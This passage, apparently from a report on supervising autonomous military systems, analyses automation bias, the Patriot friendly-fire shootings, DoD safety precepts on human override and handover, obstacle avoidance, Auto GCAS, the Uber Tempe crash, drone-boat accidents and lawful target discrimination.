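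Endsley and Kiris tested part of this argument in a 1995 experiment. People made navigation decisions with varying amounts of help from an expert system, which then failed. Those who had worked with full automation took longer to decide without it. They still perceived the relevant facts but understood them less well, which Endsley and Kiris attributed to their having watched a system solve the problem instead of working on it themselves. Partial automation did less harm. The experiment suggests that a supervisor can look at the right screen without understanding it, although choosing a route is very different from deciding whether to fire.

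Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who had studied air-defence crews for more than 35 years, reached similar conclusions in *Patriot Wars*. Automation often gives operators less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to watch. They are slower to detect anything abnormal and to resume control when it happens. An American general described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect anyone to stay highly vigilant through long, uneventful periods.

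An attentive supervisor can also fail because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking other evidence. It can lead someone to miss a problem the machine hasn't reported, or to follow a wrong recommendation. On the patrol vehicle, the sergeant might overlook a farmer the software hasn't marked, or approve a shot at one it has wrongly marked as hostile.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

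Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. One of the manufacturer's engineers told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where it is easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using the automatic mode.

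That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because engagements with ballistic missiles are too fast and complex for people to control each step. Hawley reports that the Army left the war with unwarranted trust in the automatic mode, then reduced its crews' experience and training. He warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper, and a specialist who investigated the 2003 shootings later told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

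During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States and four allies deployed about 60 Patriot units against ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, the units had no assigned role against aircraft. However, they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry into how a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, its flight path matched the Patriot system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and a symbol on the crew's radar showed a missile coming directly towards them. The system queried the aircraft's transponder, which should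 have identified it as friendly, but received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. They fired, and the missile killed both airmen. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from when the system classified the aircraft as a missile to when the aircraft was destroyed, but that interval includes more than the crew's decision.

Neither the battery crew nor the airmen knew that the Tornado's transponder had a fault. The inquiry thought that the transponder's power supply had probably failed without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery had working equipment for one encrypted identification code but had not loaded the unencrypted codes that all coalition aircraft used. Its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The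 inquiry thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

Patriot's classification already counted the lack of a transponder reply as a sign of a missile. The lack of a reply therefore could not independently confirm the classification for the crew, because the fault that prevented the reply had also contributed to the classification they were checking.

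The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting could have killed them if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, and the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. That training had concentrated on generic threats instead of false alarms.

Investigators gave different weight to these causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense' (2004)* reports that US Central Command found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, and that its officials attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the breadth of Patriot's criteria. Programmers had based the criteria on anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, but the inquiry thought they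 should have based them on the known Iraqi threat.

After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, which prevented them from firing. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference then created a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare for an engagement. He either didn't know or had forgotten that in automatic mode this would make the first available launcher fire. While searching for the nonexistent target, the missile hit a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot.

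An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because, in its view, he had enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight bias. Hawley doesn't say how long the director had, so it is hard to judge whether the director could have understood his mistake in time. The person who gave the order that released the weapon had not intended to fire.

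### More control for people who may not be able to use it

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, with eight successes and one probable success. But the board found three shortfalls behind the shootings: the identification system performed very poorly, air-defence systems didn't share enough information, and Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than the conditions in Iraq.

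Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,500 for each enemy missile. Patriot shot down friendly aircraft on two of those sorties, about one in 20,500, but by Hawley's count these were two of only 11 engagements. Because nearly everything in the sky was friendly, even a very low error rate per flight meant that a large share of engagements were mistakes.

The Board recommended more operator oversight and control, supported by changes to software, displays and training. It also wanted a better identification system and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The corridors may be the more dependable remedy because they leave a crew with fewer dangerous decisions to make.

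Hawley's findings suggest that the call for more human control is harder to satisfy than it sounds. In his experience, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic. Air-defence systems had operated for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined. Developers could claim to meet it with little more than someone at the console. He was also unsure what adequate training for such a job would involve.

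Hawley notes that automated systems remain unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations, where people may be needed most, which is a reason to keep the operator. But he accepts highly automated defence against a mass missile attack, because people who supervise too closely could be overwhelmed. After the F-18 incident, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. That kept the decision with people, but Hawley considered it impractical for many ballistic-missile attacks because approval would take too long.

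### A rule that the machine may never override a person

In its 2021 guide, the Department of Defense ruled out ever letting an unmanned system override human control or a request to regain it. A machine's goals may differ from those of the people in charge, and the Department said it was unknown whether designers could prevent this in a fully autonomous system. In one of the guide's examples, the human operator has greater situational awareness than the machine and uses that awareness to operate the system better.

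The operator may also know less than the software, and so may have the authority to take control but lack the information to use it safely. Suppose the sergeant sees an empty road on video that is three seconds old and takes manual control just as the software brakes for a soldier. If the rule makes the software give up the brakes, the vehicle may run the soldier down.

Other provisions in the same guide make the rule less absolute:

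- The operator should be able to take control "as appropriate and feasible".
- The system should reject commands that are invalid in its current state or break its predefined rules.
- Designers may restrict people's ability to switch off autonomous functions whose purpose is to reduce risk.

An engineer could use these provisions to keep the emergency brake active during manual driving. Some fighter aircraft already have systems that briefly take control from the pilot to avoid hitting the ground. The guide doesn't explain how its exceptions fit with a rule that allows none. A sensible reading is that people may approve a limit in advance and the machine may enforce it later, but it may not refuse an order based on limits it sets itself.

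The sergeant may leave troops without protection if he wrongly orders the gun to stop firing, but only a mistaken order to fire creates a new risk of killing a farmer. A designer could therefore make the gun obey a stop order immediately and check an order to fire against time limits, interlocks and the permitted sector. The Department of Defense recommends considering how long safety-significant commands should remain valid, and wants authorisations for previously selected targets to expire after a suitable time. These measures limit the harm from orders based on old information, but a recent order can still be wrong.

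### Taking over and handing over

The Department of Defense wants operators to take manual control if an attacker has compromised the vehicle, or if it is damaged or its functions have deteriorated. The operator's information is likely to be least reliable in these same conditions. If a cracked camera stops the navigation software from detecting the road, the operator may not be able to see the road on video either.

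For a transfer from one operator to another, the Department sets out a sequence:

1. The two operators establish communication in both directions if they are in different places.
2. The outgoing operator keeps control while the incoming operator receives the data needed to operate the system.
3. The incoming operator confirms that all the data has arrived.
4. The outgoing operator sends a message telling the incoming operator to take control.

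This prevents a gap in which each operator thinks the other is in charge, but it doesn't ensure that the incoming operator has understood the data. A programme could add a short test between the last two steps, in which the incoming sergeant states whether the gun is armed, which mode the vehicle is in and how many people are in the danger area. If he gets one wrong, the outgoing sergeant keeps control while they resolve it.

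The sequence is also hard to follow in an emergency. The Department lists a threat to the operator's position as one reason for a transfer, and an operator under threat may have little time to answer questions. If his console has failed, another operator may have to take control without his help.

The precept requires an operator to retain control during a transfer, so it fits poorly when software hands control to a person. The rule against overriding people requires the software to give up control on request, but not to confirm that the person is ready. Suppose the patrol vehicle travels at three metres per second and the sergeant needs 20 seconds to understand the situation. With three seconds of video delay and one second for his command to arrive, the vehicle covers 72 metres before he can affect its movement. The software would have to request help at least that far from the hazard.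 If it can't, it should bring the vehicle to a safe stop before handing over.

The Department also wants to detect poor performance by whoever controls the system. This is especially difficult with a supervisor, because a sergeant who sees no reason to intervene and one who has fallen asleep both leave the controls alone. Slow answers to prompts may reveal a problem, but each prompt interrupts the sergeant. The guide requires only a notification, which is of little use if it goes to a sergeant who is asleep. On the patrol vehicle, the notification should also go to the duty officer, and the gun should stay safe until someone responds.

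When a machine hands a decision back to a person because its confidence is outside set limits, that person receives the cases the software finds hardest, and may receive many at once. Suppose each of the base's four vehicles classifies 100 figures an hour and normally refers 2 per cent of them to the sergeant, giving him eight decisions an hour. If fog raises the share to 20 per cent, he gets 80, or one every 45 seconds, and the fog obscures his view as much as the machine's.

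A referral therefore needs a default for when the sergeant doesn't answer. For target recognition, the default can be not to fire. The referral should also include something more useful to him than the software's uncertain answer, such as a closer image or the duty log showing that a repair crew is out.

### Displays, adjustable autonomy and training

A better display could show why the software reached its answer and how uncertain that answer is. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile. A fuller display might have shown them that the classification was based partly on a missing transponder reply, that their battery lacked one set of codes, and that the criteria covered missiles Iraq wasn't known to have. They might still have fired, but they would have had specific reasons to doubt the symbol.

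Explanations take time to read, however, and a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer could make an operator less likely to question it. Displaying the software's confidence doesn't solve this problem, because software can report high confidence in a wrong answer. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, a display that advised operators about busy periods ahead made their awareness worse. A programme therefore has to test whether a display helps people catch errors, including those that come with a convincing explanation. Hawley describes most design guidance in this area as rules of thumb, and says teams often have to find out what works by trial and error with prototypes and experienced users.

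A display should also show what a command will do. A warning that "ready" would trigger an automatic launch would probably have helped the tactical director more than an explanation of how the software had classified the track. The Department of Defense recommends separating the controls for autonomous functions from other controls and making operators aware whenever autonomous behaviour is in use.

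Adjustable autonomy gives people options between fully manual and fully automatic operation. The Department calls it flexible autonomy and defines it as the ability to switch autonomous behaviours on or off after deployment without reprogramming. Staff at a base could let the vehicle steer itself on familiar roads while requiring approval for every shot, then turn self-steering off if a new camera performed poorly. Hawley thought Patriot's automatic mode lacked these intermediate controls.

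Each added setting is something else the operator has to know. The F-18 incident happened after commanders had added a pause by changing the launchers' status but not the engagement mode. The tactical director misunderstood the resulting combination of settings.

Testing also gets harder. The Department wants programmes to assess safety-significant functions for every combination of the system's capabilities. Ten functions that can each be on or off have 1,024 combinations, which would take more than four years to assess at one per working day. A few approved combinations would be easier to test and remember. In the Department's example of an untested change, removing a drone's remote-control function also removes the verification of messages to it, and a corrupted message then makes the drone's software unstable.

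Training is the remedy with the most direct evidence from Patriot, and that evidence is not encouraging. After the shootings, the Army added similar incidents to its courses and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that the same kinds of errors still occurred in operational tests of software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script. He gave no error rates from before and after the changes, so his account doesn't show whether training reduced these errors.

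The test also involved only limited training. Courses hadn't become much longer, and Army personnel practices moved operators out of hands-on roles before they became truly proficient. Hawley recommends training on difficult, unfamiliar cases that teach crews when to trust the system and when to examine it more closely. He also warns that the extreme situations in which skilled intervention matters most are hard to simulate. A programme that relies on training would need to test crews on faults they haven't rehearsed and retest them after months of uneventful supervision.

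### When a fallible supervisor is an independent check

One reply to this evidence is that an unreliable supervisor can still be useful. If the software proposes a dangerous shot once in 1,000 attempts and the sergeant stops 68 per cent of those shots, a dangerous shot gets through about once in 3,200 attempts. A supervisor who caught only one error in ten would still prevent some deaths.

The calculation assumes that the sergeant is equally likely to catch an error whatever its cause. If half of the software's errors come from faulty data that also appears on his screen, and he catches none of these, about one dangerous shot in 1,500 gets through. He then provides less than half the protection the first calculation suggested.

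Separate information is therefore the most important condition for independence. The Department of Defense wants designers to minimise failures in which one cause disables several functions, and suggests a separate command path for the abort control. The supervisor's sources of information need similar separation. A second camera helps if the first one breaks but not if fog obscures the view of both, whereas a phone call to the repair crew would work in either case.

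If there is time, the supervisor should also form his own view before he sees the software's answer, because its label may influence how he interprets an unclear picture. His training matters for the same reason. Hawley observed that crews drilled in rote procedures become brittle in the same way as the system's algorithms, so they are likely to fail in the same unusual situations and add little to the software.

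Finally, the supervisor must be free to disagree with the software. The Army had taught Patriot crews to trust the system and engage early, which made it harder for the crew that shot down the Tornado to use even the minute they had. A programme can test for this freedom by showing supervisors realistic errors, including some that affect their own screens, and recording how often they reject the software's answer. It should also record how often they reject correct answers, because a sergeant who overrides good braking decisions can cause the accidents he is there to prevent.

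The supervisor's presence can also weaken other protections. The US software-safety matrix requires less rigorous checking when a person has to complete a command and redundant protection is in place. If engineers omit checks because they expect the supervisor to catch errors, the supervisor has to make up for the errors those checks would have found.

In the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, a second operator at the console would have seen the same symbol and probably had the same training. A direct link to someone with a wider view of the airspace would have been a more independent check.

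## Moving safely and avoiding obstacles

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, but a patrol vehicle may have only two or three seconds to brake for someone on the road. A sergeant watching delayed video can't react that quickly, so engineers usually let software on the vehicle judge whether the path is clear. This judgement is also easier than choosing targets, because the vehicle should brake whoever is in the way, and an unnecessary stop seldom kills anyone.

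Someone or something also has to control the vehicle when the radio link fails. In 2021 the Department of Defense gave the example of a ground vehicle that loses communications, keeps rolling down a slope and hits people or other vehicles. In another example, a vehicle without a command signal drives itself to a preset exit point at reduced speed, using obstacle sensors at the rear.

The case for leaving these judgements to the machine is weaker when the vehicle is slow enough for a person to react in time. That case can fail altogether when stopping is dangerous, or when the vehicle has to decide whether it may drive through something.

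### Detecting, avoiding and negotiating

In its 2007 guide, the Department of Defense listed obstacle avoidance and manoeuvring near people among the activities that require a focus on situational awareness. These activities involve several tasks. Detecting an obstacle means registering that something is in the path, avoiding it means stopping or steering around it, and negotiating it means deciding that the vehicle can safely pass over or through it.

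Tall grass can look as solid as a wall to a laser scanner, so a vehicle that only detects and avoids obstacles will stop at every overgrown verge. To keep moving, it has to be allowed to drive through grass, and it must then be able to detect a person lying there. A thermal camera may detect the person, unless the ground is at a similar temperature.

Telling a person from an object is vital if a vehicle may drive through some of the things it detects, but hardly matters if it stops for everything. People also move and respond to the vehicle, so the software has to predict what they will do. The 2021 guide says unmanned systems need to distinguish humans from potential obstacles, but sets no detection rate or range.

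One way to divide the work is for the software to stop the vehicle and the sergeant to decide whether it may continue. Once the vehicle has stopped, a few seconds' delay does little harm, and he can zoom in, check the duty log or send someone to look. This works on a quiet perimeter road, but less well under fire.

### The stopping distance

A vehicle travels some distance before its brakes take effect, and more while it slows down. If *v* is its speed, *t* the total delay and *a* the rate of braking, the stopping distance is

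*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ (2 × *a*).

Suppose, for illustration, that the patrol vehicle travels at 10 metres per second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The two-second delay for the remote operator assumes a faster link than in the earlier examples.

| Who brakes | Total delay | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote operator | 2 seconds | 20 metres | 12.5 metres | 32.5 metres |
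| Onboard system | 0.2 seconds | 2 metres | 12.5 metres | 14.5 metres |

If the sensors first detect a person at 25 metres, only the onboard system can stop the vehicle in time. With a remote operator, the vehicle starts to slow only 5 metres from the person and hits them at about 7.7 metres per second. For the operator to stop it in time from the same initial speed, video, recognition and command together would have to take no more than 1.25 seconds.

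A remote operator could make this judgement if the vehicle drove more slowly. At 8 metres per second he needs 24 metres to stop, which is just short enough if he is looking at the right screen at the right moment. At 5 metres per second he needs about 13 metres. A programme that says a human can't make this judgement may therefore be unwilling to reduce the vehicle's speed.

Sometimes the onboard system can't stop the vehicle in time either. On a slippery road that halves the braking rate, braking alone takes 25 metres, and the onboard system's total stopping distance rises to 27 metres. If someone steps out from behind a shed 10 metres ahead, the system can't stop in time even on a dry road unless the vehicle has already slowed to about 8 metres per second. The software needs to account for grip and blind corners as well as people.

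These distances also depend on the sensors detecting the person as soon as he is within range. If the software waits for several images to confirm that he is there, each extra tenth of a second adds a metre.

### Software that takes control from a pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), first fitted to F-16 fighters, takes control from a pilot who is about to hit the ground. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities come from flying into terrain. Warrior Maven's *The Technology is Already Saving Fighter Pilots and F-16 Aircraft* quotes an Air Force official who blamed most aircraft losses on pilots having too much to do. Pilots can also pass out under high acceleration.

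The software continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately began a recovery, rolling upright and pulling up at about five times the force of gravity. It compares this path with a stored map of the terrain and a safety margin above it. The software takes control only when the path is about to enter that margin, then flies the recovery and gives control back.

No single warning height would work, because the height a pull-up needs depends on speed and dive angle. If the wings are already level, a rough estimate is

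*h* = *v*² × (1 − cos θ) ÷ *a*,

where θ is the dive angle and *a* is the upward acceleration left after gravity, about 39 metres per second squared in a five-g pull-up. In a 30-degree dive at 200 metres per second, the aircraft needs about 137 metres. In a 60-degree dive at 300 metres per second, it needs about 1,150. The system likewise acted at different heights in two incidents over a Nevada range, at about 2,600 feet in one and 4,000 feet in the other. Popular Science reports that both pilots had lost consciousness, came round during the pull-up and helped with the recovery.

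Pilots sometimes dive at the ground deliberately, for example to attack with a gun, so the system waits until a pilot would normally have pulled up. In the 30-degree dive, the aircraft descends 100 metres every second. If the software acted two seconds earlier, it would take over at 337 metres instead of 137, and the pilot might still be aiming and intending to pull out. A pilot who has not pulled up by 137 metres is probably unconscious, disoriented or mistaken.

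The late trigger is the main protection against nuisance activations, meaning pull-ups the pilot doesn't need. It only works with accurate maps and navigation, since errors in either would require a larger safety margin and earlier action. The developers' first aim was to do no harm, their second was not to impede the pilot, and their third was to prevent collisions. Defence Blog notes that the pilot can override the software if it is wrong.

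In September 2014 the U.S. Air Force began retrofitting the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) to later F-16s. Air Force Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months, pulling one out of a steep strafing dive a split second before impact. The highest official count, on an undated Air Force Research Laboratory page, is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, claims 12 F-16s and 13 pilots on its *Auto GCAS* page. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22 saves. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes work to expand and upgrade the system but gives no total.

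The saves of unconscious pilots are strong evidence for the system, because no warning could have made those pilots pull up in time. But a count of saves doesn't show how often the system interrupted a pilot who had the dive under control, and it doesn't confirm the laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98 per cent of flights into terrain.

The system has authority over the pilot because its task is narrow. The ground doesn't move, engineers can map it in advance, and pulling up is almost always the right response. The software takes over only briefly, when waiting any longer would probably kill the pilot. Delay can also be fatal when a patrol vehicle needs to brake, but nobody can predict exactly where a soldier will step.

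### The Tempe collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the car's software had done.

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
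| 5.2 seconds | The software classifies her as an unknown object and treats her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 seconds | The classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 seconds | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 seconds | It again treats her as an unknown object, now partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 seconds | It classifies her as a bicycle fully in the car's path, recognises the danger and starts a one-second pause |
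| 0.2 seconds | The pause ends, the car starts to slow and an alarm sounds |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour, or 20 metres per second, so the first detection came roughly 110 metres before the impact. Even at the modest braking rate used for the patrol vehicle, it could have stopped in 54 metres. The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, but the software failed at comprehension and projection. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, which would have shown her crossing the road. Uber's engineers hadn't provided for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

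The engineers had added the one-second pause to prevent sharp braking for false alarms. Auto GCAS also waits for this reason, but it calculates how long it can safely wait. Uber's pause was fixed, and in Tempe it used up most of the time left before impact, when hard braking could still have made the collision less severe.

Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking system during self-driving to prevent it and the self-driving system from interfering with each other. That left the human operator as the safeguard, and she was watching a video on her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's safety-risk assessment and supervision of operators. Prosecutors declined to charge the company. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

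### The drone-boat accidents

In August 2025, Reuters reported two accidents during US Navy tests. In one, off California in July, a drone boat stalled unexpectedly. While officials tried to fix the software, a second boat struck its starboard side, jumped over the deck and landed back in the water. Saronic built one of the boats and BlackSea the other. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the first boat as immobile and the second as approaching at high speed.

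A few weeks earlier, a support boat had been towing another BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention.

Reuters, citing one unnamed person, attributed both accidents to software failures combined with human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' own systems and external software that controlled them. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. If this explanation is right, better sensors might not have helped, because a boat can detect an obstacle and still hit it if a command to turn never reaches the rudder.

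The towing accident was probably easier to prevent. The Department of Defense's 2021 guide recommends that restarting a system not make it move, and that designers provide a way to prevent movement during recovery. A physical cut-off for the engine would have stopped the boat from moving under its own power during the tow, whatever its software did.

After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the boats. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The pause doesn't establish that L3Harris's software caused either accident.

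A year later, both types of boat were carrying out attacks. *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* (Barrett, 2026) reports that US Central Command used three of Saronic's Corsair boats to strike a submarine and ship maintenance facility in Iran. *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that a BlackSea boat with a live warhead blew a hole in a decommissioned ship during a July exercise, but doesn't mention the 2025 accidents. By late October, the Navy wanted a more visible role for its drone boats, according to *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats* (Seck, 2026). Successful attacks show that the boats can reach a target, but they are little evidence of how the boats would behave around a stalled vessel.

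### What the rules of the air and sea require

Aviation and shipping had collision-avoidance rules long before software could steer. Regulators wrote these rules for people keeping watch by eye, and have made more progress adapting them for unmanned aircraft than for unmanned boats.

| | Aircraft | Vessels |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to watch | In the US, everyone who operates an aircraft must see and avoid others when the weather allows | Every vessel must keep a proper lookout by sight, hearing and all other suitable means |
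| How close is too close | The US technical standard for larger drones gives distances and times | No figure: vessels must act early and pass at a safe distance |
| Who gives way | Depends on position and type of aircraft; small US drones must yield to all other aircraft | Depends on position and type of vessel; the one with priority must at first hold its course and speed |
| Military craft | States must have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft | The rules apply to warships too |

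Under the standard for larger drones, "detect and avoid" equipment replaces the pilot's eyes. In the standard's basic version, a drone is too close to another aircraft if the two are within 450 feet vertically and due to pass within 4,000 feet horizontally in roughly the next 35 seconds. Engineers can test software against those figures.

Software can measure another vessel's distance and course, but the rules at sea also require judgement. A vessel with priority must hold its course, may act once the other is clearly not giving way, and must act when the other can no longer prevent a collision alone. To follow these rules, software has to infer what the other captain intends. If it turns its vessel too early, it may steer into the path of one that was about to give way.

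The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* summarises the inquiry into a collision that happened on Lake Erie in August 2024 when nobody was keeping a lookout. An unarmed 16-foot research drone was holding its position in an area where recreational boats regularly pass, with its navigation cameras off and its remote pilot working from home. A 45-foot motorboat ran over it at about 20 knots, destroying the drone and slightly injuring the boat's operator.

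The motorboat was travelling at about 10 metres per second, the same speed as the patrol vehicle in the stopping example. But at that speed a boat 500 metres away takes nearly 50 seconds to arrive, so a remote pilot who saw it coming would have had time to move the drone or sound a warning. On open water, this judgement can rest with a person if his cameras are on and he is watching them.

The NTSB found that the drone had no proper lookout and was too hard for others to see, with only one foot of hull above the water in three-foot waves. The agency issued six recommendations in October 2026 (Swanson, 2026, *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding*). In one, it asked the Coast Guard to develop national standards for unmanned vessels' visibility, collision avoidance and safe navigation.

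An armed drone boat may need to be hard to see. The harder it is to see, the less other captains can do to avoid it, and the more its own software or remote pilot has to do to prevent a collision.

### A simple check on a learned path planner

The Department of Defense gives an example of how to use path-planning software that engineers can't fully predict. A separate, deterministic stability check ensures that the planned path won't roll the vehicle over.

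On level ground, a turning vehicle tips when its sideways acceleration exceeds about *g* × *w* ÷ (2 × *h*), where *g* is gravity, *w* the distance between its tracks and *h* the height of its centre of gravity. If the tracks are 2 metres apart and the centre of gravity is 1.2 metres up, the limit is about 8.2 metres per second squared. Taking a turn with a radius of 10 metres at 10 metres per second produces 10 metres per second squared, so a rollover check rejects it. If the engineers allow only 60 per cent of the limit, the vehicle may take the same turn at up to 7 metres per second. A slope or a heavier gun on the roof would lower the limit, and a tracked vehicle might skid before it tips.

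This check is easy to verify because it uses one formula and a few measurements, but it only prevents rollovers. A path that curves gently through a group of soldiers would pass it, so the vehicle needs a separate check for people.

The two checks can conflict. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second when someone appears 12 metres ahead. The planner proposes a sharp swerve that would miss the person, but the stability check rejects it. The vehicle instead brakes in a straight line and hits the person at about 4.5 metres per second.

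The check would have protected the people inside a crewed vehicle, but here it protects only equipment, while another precept in the same guide puts the safety of personnel above the loss of an unmanned vehicle. Designers could let the vehicle risk a rollover to avoid a person, but the stability check would no longer be simple, because it would have to detect whether someone is ahead and whether others are standing where the vehicle might land. Driving more slowly near people avoids most of this conflict.

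### Moving with a live weapon

A weapon makes evasive manoeuvres more dangerous. If the gun is fixed to the patrol vehicle's hull and the vehicle swerves at 30 degrees per second during a half-second burst, the gun sweeps through 15 degrees and spreads its shots across about 26 metres at a range of 100 metres. Software that can swerve to avoid a soldier therefore has to stop the gun firing before the vehicle turns, or the shots may kill someone else. A stabilised mount would help if it can keep up with the turn.

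Firing can also reduce the information a vehicle has about its path. The Department of Defense advises designers to consider separating weapons from sensors so that firing doesn't degrade the system's video and audio. Smoke or a muzzle flash could hide a person from a camera while nearby soldiers are running for cover.

Driving safely among troops is hard even without gunfire. They crouch, lie down and wear camouflage, so a detector trained mostly on upright pedestrians may miss them. They also walk close to their vehicles for protection, so a vehicle that stops whenever someone comes within 10 metres can't travel with a squad. If engineers shorten that distance, the vehicle has to go slower to keep the same margin for stopping before it hits someone.

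Civilians may stand in front of an armed vehicle to stop it, and an enemy may send them. If the vehicle always stops, an enemy can easily trap it and its weapon, but if it pushes through, it may kill someone. The software can't decide between these by measuring distances. The vehicle should stop while a person decides what to do, and the commander has to accept before the mission that an enemy may exploit the stop.

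The precept on personnel also calls for the vehicle to put defending personnel ahead of its own survival under fire. It doesn't cover cases where defending troops would endanger civilians, so engineers can't derive a driving rule for those cases from it.

The simplest protection is to keep the weapon safe while the vehicle travels. The guide recommends loading or energising weapons as late as possible, so that a navigation error doesn't involve a live weapon. This is less useful on a patrol that may meet an enemy at any moment.

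It also doesn't solve the problem for a boat that attacks by ramming. Such a boat has to avoid every vessel it meets until the end of its mission, when it has to hit one. Its software can then no longer treat every vessel as an obstacle, and safe movement depends on whether the software, or the person directing it, has identified the right target.

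## Telling lawful targets from everything else

Target discrimination means telling intended, lawful targets from friendly forces, civilians and protected objects. A drone boat that attacks by ramming, for example, has to tell a warship from a ferry. Even if it does so perfectly, it may not detect that the warship's crew has just surrendered, or that the ferry is moored beside the warship. Discrimination is harder than braking because no default is safe for everyone. Holding a gun's fire whenever the target is uncertain may leave a sentry undefended, while firing anyway will eventually kill a civilian.

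### Four steps before a lawful shot

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, sets the standard. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) summarises the main duties: the parties must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions to protect civilians. Whoever or whatever chooses a target therefore has to complete four steps:

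1. Detect that something is there.
2. Classify it, for example as a person or a tank.
3. Identify it as hostile.
4. Judge that attacking it is lawful now.

Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next, as three cases show.

| Case | Classification | Hostile? | Lawful to attack now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrendering soldier | Person in enemy uniform | Yes, until a moment ago | No |
| Armed civilian | Person with a rifle | The rifle doesn't settle it | Only while he takes a direct part in the fighting |
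| Disabled tank | Enemy tank | Probably | Depends on its gun, its crew and what is near it |

Software could get the first two steps right for the surrendering soldier and correctly match his uniform to the enemy's, but attacking him would still be unlawful. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, provided he doesn't keep fighting or try to escape. Raised hands are easy to recognise in a clear photograph, but a soldier may instead drop his rifle, wave a shirt or lie wounded in a ditch. At long range, he may also be only a few pixels high.

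The armed civilian might be a farmer who carries a rifle to guard his sheep. Under the same treaty, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and an attacker in doubt must presume that a person is a civilian. Whether the farmer can lawfully be attacked depends on what he is doing and why, so a better rifle detector would not help much.

A tank with a broken track is still a target if its gun works. Attacking a burned-out tank would usually bring no military advantage, although it may be the hottest object on a thermal camera. Its crew may be climbing out wounded. Even when the tank is a lawful target, an attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. The attacker therefore needs to know who is sheltering behind the tank and how much its destruction matters to the battle, and identifying the object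 as a tank does not establish either fact.

The Department of Defense made a similar distinction in 2021. It listed erroneous target discrimination and carrying out orders in a way that is illegal or unethical for the situation as separate concerns. In the case of the surrendering soldier, a system can make the second error without misclassifying anything.

### When half the alarms are false

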